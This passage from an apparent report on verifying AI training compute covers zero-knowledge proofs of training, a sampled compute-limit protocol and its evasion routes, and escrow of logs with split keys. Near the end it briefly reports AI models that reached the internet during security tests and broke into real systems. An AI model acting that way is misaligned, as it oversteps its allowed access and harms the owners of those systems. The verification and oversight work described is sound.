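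The computation needed to generate the proof doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, because the proof contains no information about the training. A developer that used 10²⁴ FLOP, one that used a hundred times as much and one that stole the weights would all produce valid proofs. Even the size of the model is poor evidence of how much compute went into training it. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large network behave like a much smaller one, and the proof will still pass.

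zkLLMPoT is therefore no help with a compute limit, but it could be useful for rules about what a model does. Liang and colleagues suggest measuring how likely a model is to give refusals or toxic answers, or whether it treats two groups differently. A regulator could check such a score without a copy of the weights and without trusting a cloud company's hardware. It would have to show the developer its questions, though, which the evaluators in the 2026 Gemini pilot avoided, and would need new ones for each audit.

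Zhong and colleagues prove a different property of a finished model, that small changes to a given input can't change its answer. Their system does the computationally heavy search for a mathematical argument outside the proof and proves only that the argument is correct. For a network of 2.9 million parameters, this took 5 minutes to prove and 10 seconds to verify. Earlier systems of this kind handled only about a hundred parameters. This method is harder to apply to training, because a developer that has to show how it reached its weights can't leave the steps out of the proof.

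### From one step to a frontier training run

At 250 seconds per step, proving a million LoRA steps on a 13-billion-parameter model would take one GPU about eight years:

250 s × 1,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁸ s ≈ 7.9 years

A thousand GPUs working on different steps could finish in about three days. That figure understates the work for a frontier run, because each of these steps trains on a single piece of text, while a frontier step covers millions of tokens. Tokens are therefore a better basis for comparison than steps.

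Take the Llama 3.1 run again, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The re-measured zkLoRA needed 327 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or 0.16 seconds per token, on a model with 13 billion parameters. Meta's model is 31 times as large. Training all the weights takes about half as much computation again as LoRA, which skips the corrections to the frozen weights. If the cost of proving grows in proportion, the total is

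0.16 s × 31 × 1.5 × 15.6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ s

or roughly 3.7 million GPU-years. A million A100s would need almost four years to prove what 16,384 H100s did in about 67 days. Measured in chip-hours, the proof would take about 1,200 times as much work as the training, although on an older type of chip. If the zkLoRA measurement covered only one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the total could be some 40 times higher.

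The estimate leaves out the new commitment to the weights that full training needs at each step. Liang and colleagues' timings, between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters, imply that committing to Meta's weights once takes about 15 GPU-hours. Over a million steps, that adds about 1,700 GPU-years, or three times as much if the optimiser's running averages are included. This is less than 1% of the total, because the commitments are made only once per step and each step processes so many tokens.

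Proving a training run takes about 5 × 10⁵ times as much computation as the run itself, according to a figure attributed to Baker and colleagues. At that rate, proving Meta's 26 million chip-hours of computation would take 1.5 billion chip-years. The multiple isn't a constant, because it depends on the proof system, the number format, the hardware and how efficiently the original computation ran. The 2026 measurements suggest a lower overhead, between several hundred and several tens of thousands of times the original computation. That is progress, but a complete proof of a frontier run is still unaffordable, since a developer is unlikely to spend even a hundred times its training budget on proving that it followed the rules.

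A lower overhead matters if the verifier accepts proofs of only a sample of the work. If proving costs 1,000 times as much as training, proving one ten-thousandth of the work adds 10% to the total cost. If proving costs 5 × 10⁵ times as much, proving the same fraction raises the total to 51 times the cost of training alone. Peigné and colleagues have designed a scheme around sampled proofs.

### Where the time goes and what new hardware could save

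Progress in proving inference is the best sign that the overhead of proving training can fall further. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's forward pass over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token, on an A100. By late 2026, a system from the company Attestable could prove 53 tokens per second from the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 on one H100. That is about twenty times faster, on a better chip but with a model more than twice as large. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, Attestable's system proves 3.3 trillion operations per second, around 120 times slower than each of Meta's chips ran during training.

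Attestable's system proves multiplication of 8-bit whole numbers directly, so the same calculation on the chip can both run the model and supply the values for the proof. Xia and colleagues consider such number formats one of the main opportunities, but it is an open question whether developers could train large models in these formats without making the models worse. If training proofs reached the same 120-fold overhead, a million H100s could prove the Llama run in a little over four months.

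Specialized hardware may also help. Xia and colleagues review twenty designs for speeding up proofs, including a chip design called zkPHIRE with a reported 1,486-fold gain over an ordinary processor. But provers for large language models already run on GPUs, and the gains over GPUs are closer to 10- to 50-fold. TensorZKP, which uses the matrix units already in AI chips, reports a 36-fold gain over conventional GPU code. Even if that full gain applied to the 1,200-fold estimate above, a proof would still require about 33 times the resources of the training.

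A prover is unlikely to get the full benefit. When Chimera made sumcheck eight times faster, the complete proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the commitments then took most of the time. Xia and colleagues found that no single operation takes the most time in every case. In zkLoRA, table lookups take between 27% and 39% of the time, and none of the twenty designs focuses on them. Even if everything except the lookups became instantaneous, the proof would be at most about 3.7 times faster.

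Software improvements can also cancel each other out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should each have saved time, but proving time only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. One change replaced a method for combining large numbers with a supposedly faster one that was slower on small batches.

Only three of the twenty hardware designs were tested on neural networks. All three were tested on image networks, and one of those tests was a simulation. Chip designers also have to guess which proof system people will use when the chip is ready, since the field has changed its preferred number sizes and commitments within a few years. For a verification scheme that has to start soon, GPUs and other AI chips that developers already own are a safer choice. They also have the advantage that a treaty's inspectors would already be counting them.

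## Proving that a run stayed under a compute limit

To show that it respected a limit on training compute, a developer needs to prove only that the committed run used at most X FLOP. A run is committed if the developer published hashes of its program, dataset and starting weights before training. The proof shows that a secret program, dataset and set of weights match those hashes, and that the training they describe takes at most X operations by an agreed formula.

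A proof that one run stayed under a compute limit does not show what else the developer did. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could prove that one run used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP while training a larger model in another building. The proof would still be valid because it covers only the first run.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove that a run stayed under a compute limit, for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has built the system, and its overhead figures are estimates, apart from a few measurements of individual parts.

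### From a sealed plan to a running total

1. The developer writes a specification of one training step. It lists the layers and their dimensions, the number formats, the order of additions, the batch size, the random seeds and the way the chips exchange results. The specification stays secret.
2. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that fixes the whole plan: h = H(H(specification), root of starting weights, root of dataset, H(claims)). The claims include the compute limit, which is public.
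3. Once the hash is public, the verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This is the genesis proof, which ties the plan to a real computation.
4. During training, the chips hash six arrays of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the Merkle roots. Devices on the links between servers hash the traffic.
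5. The verifier picks steps and values to check. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats those steps, and proves that the chosen values fit the specification, the published roots and the captured traffic.
6. Each step adds its operations to a running total, which must stay within the limit:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t) ≤ limit

The captured network traffic provides an independent check on the developer's record, because a number in the record must also appear at the right position in the traffic. The capture device can be a network tap that the verifier owns or, as a weaker stopgap, a programmable network card that signs its reports.

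A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) produces the proofs by running an ordinary program and proving that it ran correctly, without revealing the program's secret inputs. Here the program is a short checker that tests the values the developer supplies, so the zkVM never repeats the training. Anyone can read the checker, which is the same for every model. The specification of the training process is one of the checker's secret inputs, unlike in the earlier proofs of training.

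The design would also check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, rather than a whole-number approximation of it. It would split each number into whole-number parts. In bfloat16, for example, 12 is 192/128 × 2³ and 0.625 is 160/128 × 2⁻¹. To multiply them, the checker multiplies 192 by 160 to get 30,720 and adds the exponents 3 and −1 to get 2. The answer is 30,720/16,384 × 2², or 7.5. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking one multiplication and one addition, including the rounding, takes about 90 equations.

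### A five-step run that passes and one that fails

Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and trains on 500 tokens per step. A step takes 6 × 1,000 × 500 = 3 million FLOP by the usual formula. The limit is 16 million FLOP. Run A keeps the same batch size, while run B doubles it starting at the fourth step.

| Step | Run A: this step | Run A: total | Run B: this step | Run B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
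| 1 | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| 2 | 3 million | 6 million | 3 million | 6 million |
| 3 | 3 million | 9 million | 3 million | 9 million |
| 4 | 3 million | 12 million | 6 million | 15 million |
| 5 | 3 million | 15 million | 6 million | 21 million |

Run A passes. Run B passes until the fifth step, when the developer can't produce a valid proof because 21 million exceeds 16 million.

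The developer of run B might try to hide the excess. It can't enter 3 million for the fourth step, because the checker calculates that figure from the sealed specification. If the specification falsely gives 500 tokens for every step, half the data in the last two steps won't fit in the declared batches, and the verifier can find this by opening some of the inputs. If the developer leaves the fifth step out of its record, the network device will have detected five rounds of exchanges, but the record will contain only four.

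The fine-tuning proofs of Akgül and colleagues already check a limit, since they fail if the developer exceeds a data quota. Peigné and colleagues attach a running total to the step proofs, which adds fewer than 100 equations per step. But the verifier requests these proofs for only a sample of steps, so a developer could lower the total between two samples. To prevent this, a working version would have to prove the addition at every step, or calculate the total from the specification and the number of steps.

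### What sampling saves and what it gives up

The shortcut for checking a matrix product, described in the previous section, works only with exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, combining the rows before multiplying gives different rounding errors from multiplying first, so a correctly computed result would fail the check. Peigné and colleagues check random entries of the result instead.

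Applying one of the attention matrices in Meta's largest model to 2,048 tokens produces about 34 million entries, each the sum of 16,384 products. Checking all of them would take about 5 × 10¹³ equations. Checking a sample of 4,605 entries takes 6.8 × 10⁹ equations, about 7,300 times fewer. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰, by the sampling formula given earlier.

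The protection across steps is much weaker. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier checks 1,000 steps, it has about a 0.004% chance of missing all the false ones. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same check has a 99% chance of missing it.

A single false step could be enough to hide that a run exceeded a compute limit. As in the fine-tuning audit described earlier, a developer could swap in weights from a secret run at one step, and the running total would omit the compute used in that run. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to find a single well-placed false step, but they don't include this swap among the ways to understate compute.

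The methods they do consider are easier to catch:

- If the weight matrices are wider than declared, the values are in the wrong places in the Merkle tree, and one opening in the genesis proof exposes this.
- Undeclared extra layers change the intermediate results and the volume of traffic.
- If the developer secretly uses twice as much data as declared, seven random openings have a 99% chance of catching it. With 10% extra data, this takes 49.
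- Extra steps show up when the verifier compares the number of exchanges on the network with the number of steps in the record.

Proving every step would also expose the swap. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Kaizen already links its proofs so that each one certifies both the current training step and the previous step's proof. Peigné and colleagues regard proving every step as a possible upgrade. It would undo much of the reduction in computation that makes their design practical.

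### The cost estimates

Peigné and colleagues put the total overhead for a 405-billion-parameter run at about 2–10% of a $100 million training budget.

| Part | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the computation repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Target for improved software (an early version added 1.6–3.3%) |
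| Storing weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated (81 TB) |
| Genesis proof and challenges | About 0.33% | Calculated |

The largest slowdown comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same result. Most of this slowdown is in the backward pass of attention, and it grows with the length of the text, from 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for 8,192.

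Those measurements don't match the way Meta trained its model. Meta split each matrix across eight chips, which then had to add their partial results together. Existing ways of making this addition repeatable lose at least 64% of the bandwidth between chips when messages are large. Peigné and colleagues think this could add 6–10% to the time for a step, although the chips might hide much of the delay by doing other work at the same time. They propose writing new software to avoid the delay.

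The estimate for hashing may also be optimistic. Xia and colleagues report that the fine-tuning audit described earlier slows training by 11–36%, depending on the model. Its design differs from this one, so the comparison is only rough.

The budget for challenges covers 10,000 small checks and some medium-sized ones, but only ten complete steps. Proving a complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000, so proving 1,000 of them would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. This estimate also assumes a complete step covers only 2,048 tokens, whereas a frontier training step processes millions. The verifier would have to check a small, randomly chosen part of each step or pay much more. Peigné and colleagues think $15,000–25,000 of proofs would be enough if the only aim is to check a compute limit, but this assumes their list of ways to cheat is complete.

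Storage could be a bigger problem than the table suggests. In the main version of the design, the verifier waits until training ends to reveal which steps it will check. The developer would therefore have to store the weights from all 100,000 steps, about 81 petabytes, or be able to recreate any of them exactly from saved checkpoints. If the verifier instead draws a sample every 100 steps, the developer can delete old weights sooner, but Peigné and colleagues have not worked out the exact guarantee for that version.

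Honest developers could also fail the check because of faulty chips. Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of this size. If each error affects a different step, a sample of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would include about one to ten of them. Repeating one of those steps on a working chip would give a result that doesn't match the record, which the rules treat as a violation. A real scheme would need to tolerate some faults, but a cheater could then try to disguise false steps as hardware errors.

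### The unsolved proof of backpropagation

Peigné and colleagues consider proving backpropagation, the backward pass of training, the riskiest step. In one passage they state that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with at least a million parameters. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Sun and colleagues did this for networks of about 10 million parameters, as did Kaizen.

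Their detailed description of the problem is narrower. They want a proof for a transformer whose gradients (the corrections to its weights) match the GPU's floating-point results bit for bit. The earlier systems use whole-number arithmetic, and none of them proves the full training of a transformer. Ray and El Jazmi (2025) report "fully provable back-propagation" inside a secure virtual machine, but they also replaced floating-point numbers with a fixed-point format. So none of these systems combines a complete transformer, a full backward pass and the chip's own arithmetic.

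The backward pass consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass, which is some reason for optimism. Matching the chip's arithmetic exactly may be harder. Peigné and colleagues' estimate of the overhead assumes that the chip adds one product at a time and rounds each result in the standard way. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that the matrix units in NVIDIA's chips first align numbers to a common exponent, and that the order of addition depends on the software. Its emulator also uses a 4 GB table to reproduce a single instruction for calculating exponentials. A proof would have to account for these details, probably separately for each type of chip, and might then need more than 90 equations per operation.

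Success at a million parameters would show that the method works in principle, but Meta's model is about 400,000 times larger. If the attempt revealed a fundamental obstacle, Peigné and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol.

### The 36-month timetable

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 if work began when they published. They expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years. The 36-month estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. Besides backpropagation, the most urgent are making attention repeatable with little slowdown and finding a standard way to match captured traffic to the numbers in the developer's record. Matching the traffic is difficult because NVIDIA's communication software has no stable public format for the data it sends.

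The response since June has been cautious. Xia and colleagues treat the design as a research agenda and list committing first and proving later among their medium-term goals. Cankaya calls zero-knowledge proofs a "tentative plan B", to be used if they mature, and would rely on guarded examination rooms in the meantime. Wang has received a grant to continue the work, starting with limits on FLOP in the main phase of training. In the project description, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), Wang says the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are either too expensive or insecure.

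### What the design still reveals

The design keeps the architecture secret, but Peigné and colleagues concede that a verifier could infer the number of layers and the approximate scale of the model. The verifier can work out the number of layers by counting the published roots. At six roots per layer, Meta's 126-layer model would produce 756 roots at every step. The verifier also learns the limit, the number of steps and the training schedule. As with other sealed logs, the timing of the roots can also show when the developer trains.

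Peigné and colleagues make the running total public, so the verifier would learn the exact training compute and not just whether it was below the limit. The Llama example showed that a competitor who knows that figure can sometimes estimate both the model's size and the amount of training data. The developer could avoid revealing the figure by committing to the total and proving only that it was below the limit.

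Responsibility for the network device is also unclear. The safest version uses a tap that the verifier owns. But in the formal security analysis, the device protects the developer's traffic with a secret key that the verifier must not learn, because anyone with the key could test guesses about the data. The developer would therefore have to rely on the verifier's own device to keep the key from the verifier. The analysis doesn't cover theft of the key or collusion between the developer and the device.

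### What the design doesn't cover

The base design covers only the main training phase of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Peigné and colleagues chose this case because it is the simplest and later training builds on it. They acknowledge that developers increasingly rely on methods the design does not cover.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would also have to commit to and prove the choice of experts for each token. For reinforcement learning, the developer would need to fix the random seeds and prove how the model generated each answer and how the training program scored it. If a legal limit covers all the compute behind a model, a proof that the main phase used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't show that the model stayed under 10²⁵, because reinforcement learning might have added another 5 × 10²⁴.

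Training across several data centres is also excluded, because different companies may control different parts of the network. Within a single site, the devices detect only traffic between servers, so they would miss both the exchanges among the eight chips that shared each matrix in Meta's run and any separate job small enough to fit inside one server.

### From one run to everything a developer did

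A developer with unmonitored chips could train secretly for as long as it liked and then use the result as the starting weights of the declared run, which is easier than swapping weights in the middle of a run. In the base design, the developer commits to the starting weights but doesn't prove that they are untrained. A rule could require the developer to generate them from a public random seed and prove that it did so. Peigné and colleagues leave this to a later version.

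This would stop the developer from building on a secret run, but the developer could still train and use a separate model. To rule that out, the verifier has to account for the work on all the developer's other chips.

One approach is to prove that the other work wasn't frontier training without revealing what it was. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that inference naturally has a property called compartmentalization and that frontier training necessarily lacks it. A data centre that could prove its workloads had this property could keep serving customers without disclosing their requests.

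Another approach is to leave no spare capacity for secret training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker to make chips answer challenges about their memory or prove that they have erased it. A chip that has to fill its memory with data the verifier chose has no room for a hidden model at that moment.

These methods would need to account for nearly all of a company's computation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers accounting for more than 95% of all computation as one way to make secret training much slower, but its author knew of no prototype that had achieved this. Even 95% would be too little to enforce a fixed limit on a very large company. For the company with a million H100s in the earlier example, the remaining 5% could amount to about 2 × 10²⁶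 FLOP in three months, roughly 20 times the EU threshold.

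## Leaving the raw logs with a third party

Sealed logs, guarded examination rooms and sampled proofs all depend on the prover still having its detailed records when the verifier asks about them. A prover that expects to fail the check can delete the records, claim that a disk failed or refuse to open them. The verifier can use hashes to detect an altered record, but not to recover a deleted one. Escrow addresses this problem by giving the records, or the means of reading them, to a third party that releases them only under agreed conditions.

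### Four forms of escrow

| What the agent does | What a dishonest or hacked agent could leak | What happens if the prover stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Holds readable logs | Everything | The verifier can still get the logs |
| Holds encrypted logs without the key | Their size and timing | The logs survive, but nobody outside can read them |
| Holds only the key | Nothing, unless the thief also has the encrypted logs | The prover can delete the encrypted logs |
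| Audits on the prover's site and keeps nothing | Whatever the auditors remember | The audit ends, leaving only its earlier findings |

An agent with readable logs can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. It would also be an excellent target for thieves.

Each of the two forms that use encryption leaves the prover a way to obstruct, but they work much better together. The prover encrypts every record with a public key, which can't decrypt it. One agent stores the encrypted records, and another holds the private key needed to decrypt them. Neither agent can read the records alone, and the prover can't take them back.

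However, an agent can't tell whether a deposit contains genuine, readable logs without opening it, so a prover could send encrypted gibberish for years before anyone noticed. The prover's earlier commitments would reveal the substitution, but only after someone decrypted the deposit. The agents should therefore open a few random records about once a month, in a secure examination environment, to check that they are legible and match the published hashes.

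An on-site audit avoids creating another copy of the logs that could be stolen, but auditors check only what they think of at the time and can't return to the records later.

### When the agent may release the logs

The release rule matters as much as the encryption, because an agent that opens the logs whenever a government asks gives little protection. The rule below illustrates what a contract or treaty might contain. Its deadlines and majorities are invented.

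| Trigger | Who decides | What the agent releases | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover fails a challenge and can't explain it within 14 days | A technical panel that both sides appoint | The challenged records and others from the same job | Examiners in a guarded room |
| A serious incident, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems | The regulator, with a judge's approval | Records of the model involved from the previous 30 days | The incident investigators |
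| A court order | The court | The records that the order names | The court and its experts |
| A treaty vote | Three-quarters of the members, with the accused state not voting | Records from named sites and dates | Inspectors on the prover's territory |

The contract would have to define "serious incident" narrowly, or a regulator could use any minor malfunction as an excuse to search the logs for unrelated violations. It should also require separate decisions to release job records, weights and customers' conversations. A failed check on a compute total is a good reason to read job records but rarely justifies reading customers' conversations.

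Such a rule would fit well with the increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence that Baker and colleagues describe. The verifier first asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It then investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by sampling more of its work. If that doesn't settle the matter, the compliance tests can release more information, and a growing number of people can read the prover's declarations, starting with the prover's own staff. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some of its chips during the investigation.

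Using the prover's own staff as the third party discloses almost nothing new. In one version, the prover loads a personal computer with its training code and its account of how it divided its compute. An employee reads the parts about their own work while a representative of each side sits nearby, unable to see the screen. The verifier can take away a hash to check that the employee read the same declarations that the prover made elsewhere. The employee can report false declarations, but this works only if they are willing to speak up, and Baker and colleagues are unsure whether whistleblower programmes would overcome a determined effort to keep staff loyal and poorly informed.

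Escrow also makes it safer to warn the prover before investigators read the logs. When the prover holds the only copy, a warning gives it time to destroy evidence. If an escrow agent already has a copy, the contract can allow the prover, say, ten days to raise an objection with an independent judge, and the agent keeps the logs sealed until the judge rules. In an emergency, the judge could shorten the objection period to a day. Investigators would delete their working copies when the case closed, and the agent would tell the prover exactly which records they had read.

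Different records need different retention periods. A contract might set five years for job records, in case a violation is discovered late, and 30 days for customers' conversations. Deletion is hard to verify because the agent could have made a copy. Encryption helps because destroying the key makes every copy of the encrypted records unreadable, including any the agent secretly kept.

### Splitting the key among five holders

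One agent with the only key could abuse it, lose it or give it up under pressure. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can divide a key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it.

Suppose the key is 11. All arithmetic here keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 18 becomes 1. The prover, or a device that both sides trust, picks two random numbers, say 3 and 4, and uses them to draw a curve that starts at the key:

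f(x) = 11 + 3x + 4x²

Each holder gets one point on the curve. The first gets f(1) = 18, which becomes 1. The others get f(2) = 16, f(3) = 5, f(4) = 2 and f(5) = 7. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work back to its starting value. For the first three holders the formula is

key = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 48 + 5 = −40

and adding 51, which is a multiple of 17, gives 11.

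If the first two holders collude, they can reduce the formula to key = 6 + f(3), but they don't know f(3), which could be any number from 0 to 16. Each gives a different key, so all 17 keys remain equally likely and the two holders have learned nothing about the key. A real key would have about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and more computing power wouldn't help these two find it.

Opening the logs requires shares from three of the five holders. Two corrupt holders therefore can't open them on their own, and a lawful release can still go ahead if two holders are missing. However, any three holders can open the logs without permission, or block a lawful release by refusing to take part. Requiring only two shares would make a release harder to block, but it would also let two holders open the logs without permission.

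In a treaty between two rivals, each rival might hold one share, and three neutral parties might each hold one of the others. The verifier would need help from two neutral parties to open the logs secretly, and the prover would need help from two to block a release. The neutral parties should be in different countries, so that no single court or intelligence service can compel enough of them. If each of the five holders independently had a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least three being compromised that year would be about 0.1%. But if they all used the same software, one flaw could compromise them all at once.

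Two practical problems remain. The first is that a holder can submit a false share. If the third holder submitted 6 instead of 5, the formula would give 12, the logs would not open, and no one would know which holder was responsible. Commitments to the shares solve this by letting the other holders check each share before using it. The second problem is that whoever combines the shares sees the whole key. Using a separate key for each site and week limits what a single release can expose. Other methods let the holders decrypt a record jointly without assembling the key.

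### Storing less, and what storage costs

Even encrypted storage worries some customers. AI companies offer some of them "zero data retention", and laws may restrict where medical records or classified documents can be kept. Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the risk when the prover stores the logs. Most of these could also reduce what an agent has to hold.

- Customers with small amounts of data could be exempt, and simply state that their use complied. Hiding a large violation would then take an implausible number of accomplices. But such customers might not notice that they were getting answers from a smaller model than the provider claimed, which would leave compute unaccounted for.
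- Large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request. Since the customer is independent of the developer, this is already a kind of escrow.
- The prover could delete data after a few days if no discrepancy appeared.
- It could encrypt the data and keep it in a physically secure building in the data owner's own country.
- It could store only a random sample. For example, it could send the verifier hashes of all its data, and the verifier could choose some without seeing what they referred to.

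If the prover is still working when it learns which records the verifier has picked for the sample, it can change its behaviour, perhaps by generating duplicates until the verifier picks one. A sample is also of little use after an incident. If the prover kept 1% of its records, there would be a 99% chance that it had discarded any particular conversation the investigators wanted.

Saving money isn't a strong reason to store less. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add on the order of 0.01% to the cost of processing it. They assume a 2-terabyte drive costs $90, lasts a year and holds each month's data for a month:

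$90 ÷ (2 × 10¹² bytes × 12) ≈ $3.8 × 10⁻¹² per byte

Processing the same byte with a 70-billion-parameter model costs about $2 × 10⁻⁸, even on a fully used H100 at $2 an hour. Storing one copy of the byte for a month costs about 0.02% of that, and storing three copies for a year would cost about 0.7%.

That estimate excludes an outside agent's buildings, guards and staff, and it covers only the text of requests and answers. Training records are much bulkier. At the same price, drives for a single copy of the 81 petabytes of saved weights in Peigné and colleagues' design would cost about $3.6 million, or 3.6% of their $100 million training budget. Transfer time is a bigger obstacle than the price of drives, because sending all of it to an agent over a 100-gigabit link would take 75 days, slightly longer than the Llama run itself.

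### Must the data stay on the prover's site?

Cankaya's rule that confidential data must never leave the monitored site, even encrypted, would forbid most kinds of escrow. The rule makes sense for model weights because a thief could quickly put them to use.

The argument for leaving the logs with a third party is that a prover with the only copy controls the evidence against it. Shavit proposes treating missing records as a violation, but this deters deletion only if the penalty for missing records is at least as severe as the penalty for what they would have revealed. Otherwise, a state about to be caught training a forbidden model might destroy its records, blame a fire, and accept the lesser penalty.

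Companies can also miss evidence by accident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into real systems, and finding three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

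Anthropic still had the transcripts and reported the case itself, so this is not evidence of concealment. It does suggest that preparing records for an outsider can expose gaps in an internal search. It also counts against very short retention periods, because nobody could have found the fourth case in August if Anthropic had deleted the January transcripts after a few days.

A compromise is to store different levels of the log in different places. Weights and full training traces could stay on site in a storage room with two locks, one for each side, so that the prover couldn't remove anything unnoticed. The smaller job records could go to an agent in encrypted form, with the key split among several holders. The prover could still destroy the storage room, but investigators could learn from the job records what had been in it. Rival states might refuse even this arrangement, but a domestic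 regulator has less reason to, because the agent would be subject to the same courts as the developer.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long used a similar compromise. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a state can ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of sending it to the agency, as long as the information remains available there for further examination. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors also read the logs of monitoring devices on site under the owner's supervision, and that the owner may inspect a random sample of the devices for hidden functions.

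### How earlier escrow schemes have worked

**Software source code.** A company that depends on another firm's software often asks the firm to deposit the source code, the human-readable version that programmers edit, with an agent. If the firm goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product, the agent gives the customer the code. These triggers are clear, and a bankruptcy is easy to confirm, but the deposits themselves have often been poor. In a 2008 article for *CIO* magazine, the lawyers Shawn Helms and Alfred Cheng cited figures from the escrow company Iron Mountain, which found more than 97% of the deposits it analysed to be incomplete. About three-quarters needed further help from the developers to become a working program. Iron Mountain sold testing services, so it had an interest in reporting problems, and customers may have asked it to test the deposits they were most worried about.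 A developer hiding a training run would also have a strong reason to sabotage its deposit, which a software vendor usually has little reason to do.

**Government key escrow.** The Clipper chip, an American encryption device, came with an escrow scheme. The government planned to split each chip's key between two federal agencies, which would combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way around this. Each message carried a block of data that the police needed to identify the right key, but the receiving chip checked the block with only a 16-bit checksum. By trying about 65,000 forged blocks, a user could find one that the other chip would accept but the police couldn't use. Depositing encrypted gibberish that passes an automatic test, in place of real logs, would work the same way.

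In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) argued more broadly that a store of keys creates a valuable new target, that insiders could abuse it, and that nobody knew how to run one securely for millions of users when police wanted keys within two hours at any time of day. The argument about scale applies only weakly to AI logs, because only a few dozen developers would need escrow and a release could take days. The argument about valuable targets applies strongly, because one break-in at a log agent could expose several leading AI companies, whose logs would interest a foreign state more than most people's phone calls do.

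**Derivatives trade repositories.** After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required firms to report privately negotiated derivatives trades to central databases, so that regulators could see who owed what to whom. These repositories hold readable records, like an agent in the first row of the table of escrow forms. Regulators couldn't always get or use the data. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the US derivatives regulator, complained that its staff couldn't find the "London Whale" trades in their files, even though the trades had cost JPMorgan about $6 billion and made headlines around the world. In 2016 the European markets authority fined one repository €64,000 after delays in regulators' access had grown from two days to 62.

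American law originally let foreign regulators see a repository's data only if they promised to cover its legal costs. Many couldn't legally make that promise, and Congress removed the condition in 2015. A treaty on AI logs could easily run into the same problem if it demanded guarantees that some members' laws forbid.

Under the European rules, both parties to a trade report it. If the two reports disagree, at least one is wrong. A cloud provider and its customer could likewise each deposit a record of the same job. This wouldn't help with developers that own their data centres.

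#### Leaks at the IAEA and the OPCW

International inspectors' strict confidentiality rules have failed in several ways. In November 2012 hackers published the contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA, after stealing the details from an old server. In 2015 the Associated Press published a draft of a confidential arrangement for inspecting the Iranian military site at Parchin. News agencies also regularly quote the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran soon after it sends them to member states. This suggests that sharing a document with every member of a treaty body is close to publishing it. Those reports are summaries, though, so the leaks don't prove that detailed records from nuclear plants are equally exposed.

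A better-documented case involves the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which investigated an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. In May 2019 a website published an internal assessment of two gas cylinders from the site, and critics used it to challenge the official findings. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blames two former inspectors for mishandling confidential information. Both had signed secrecy agreements that remained in force after they left.

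The first inspector had asked university professors to help with an unauthorised study, telling them that the organisation had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but investigators found documents and images on it in the OPCW's highest secrecy category, "Highly Protected". He also exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The second inspector continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation. Neither inspector cooperated with the investigators, who interviewed 29 people but couldn't establish who had given the document to the website.

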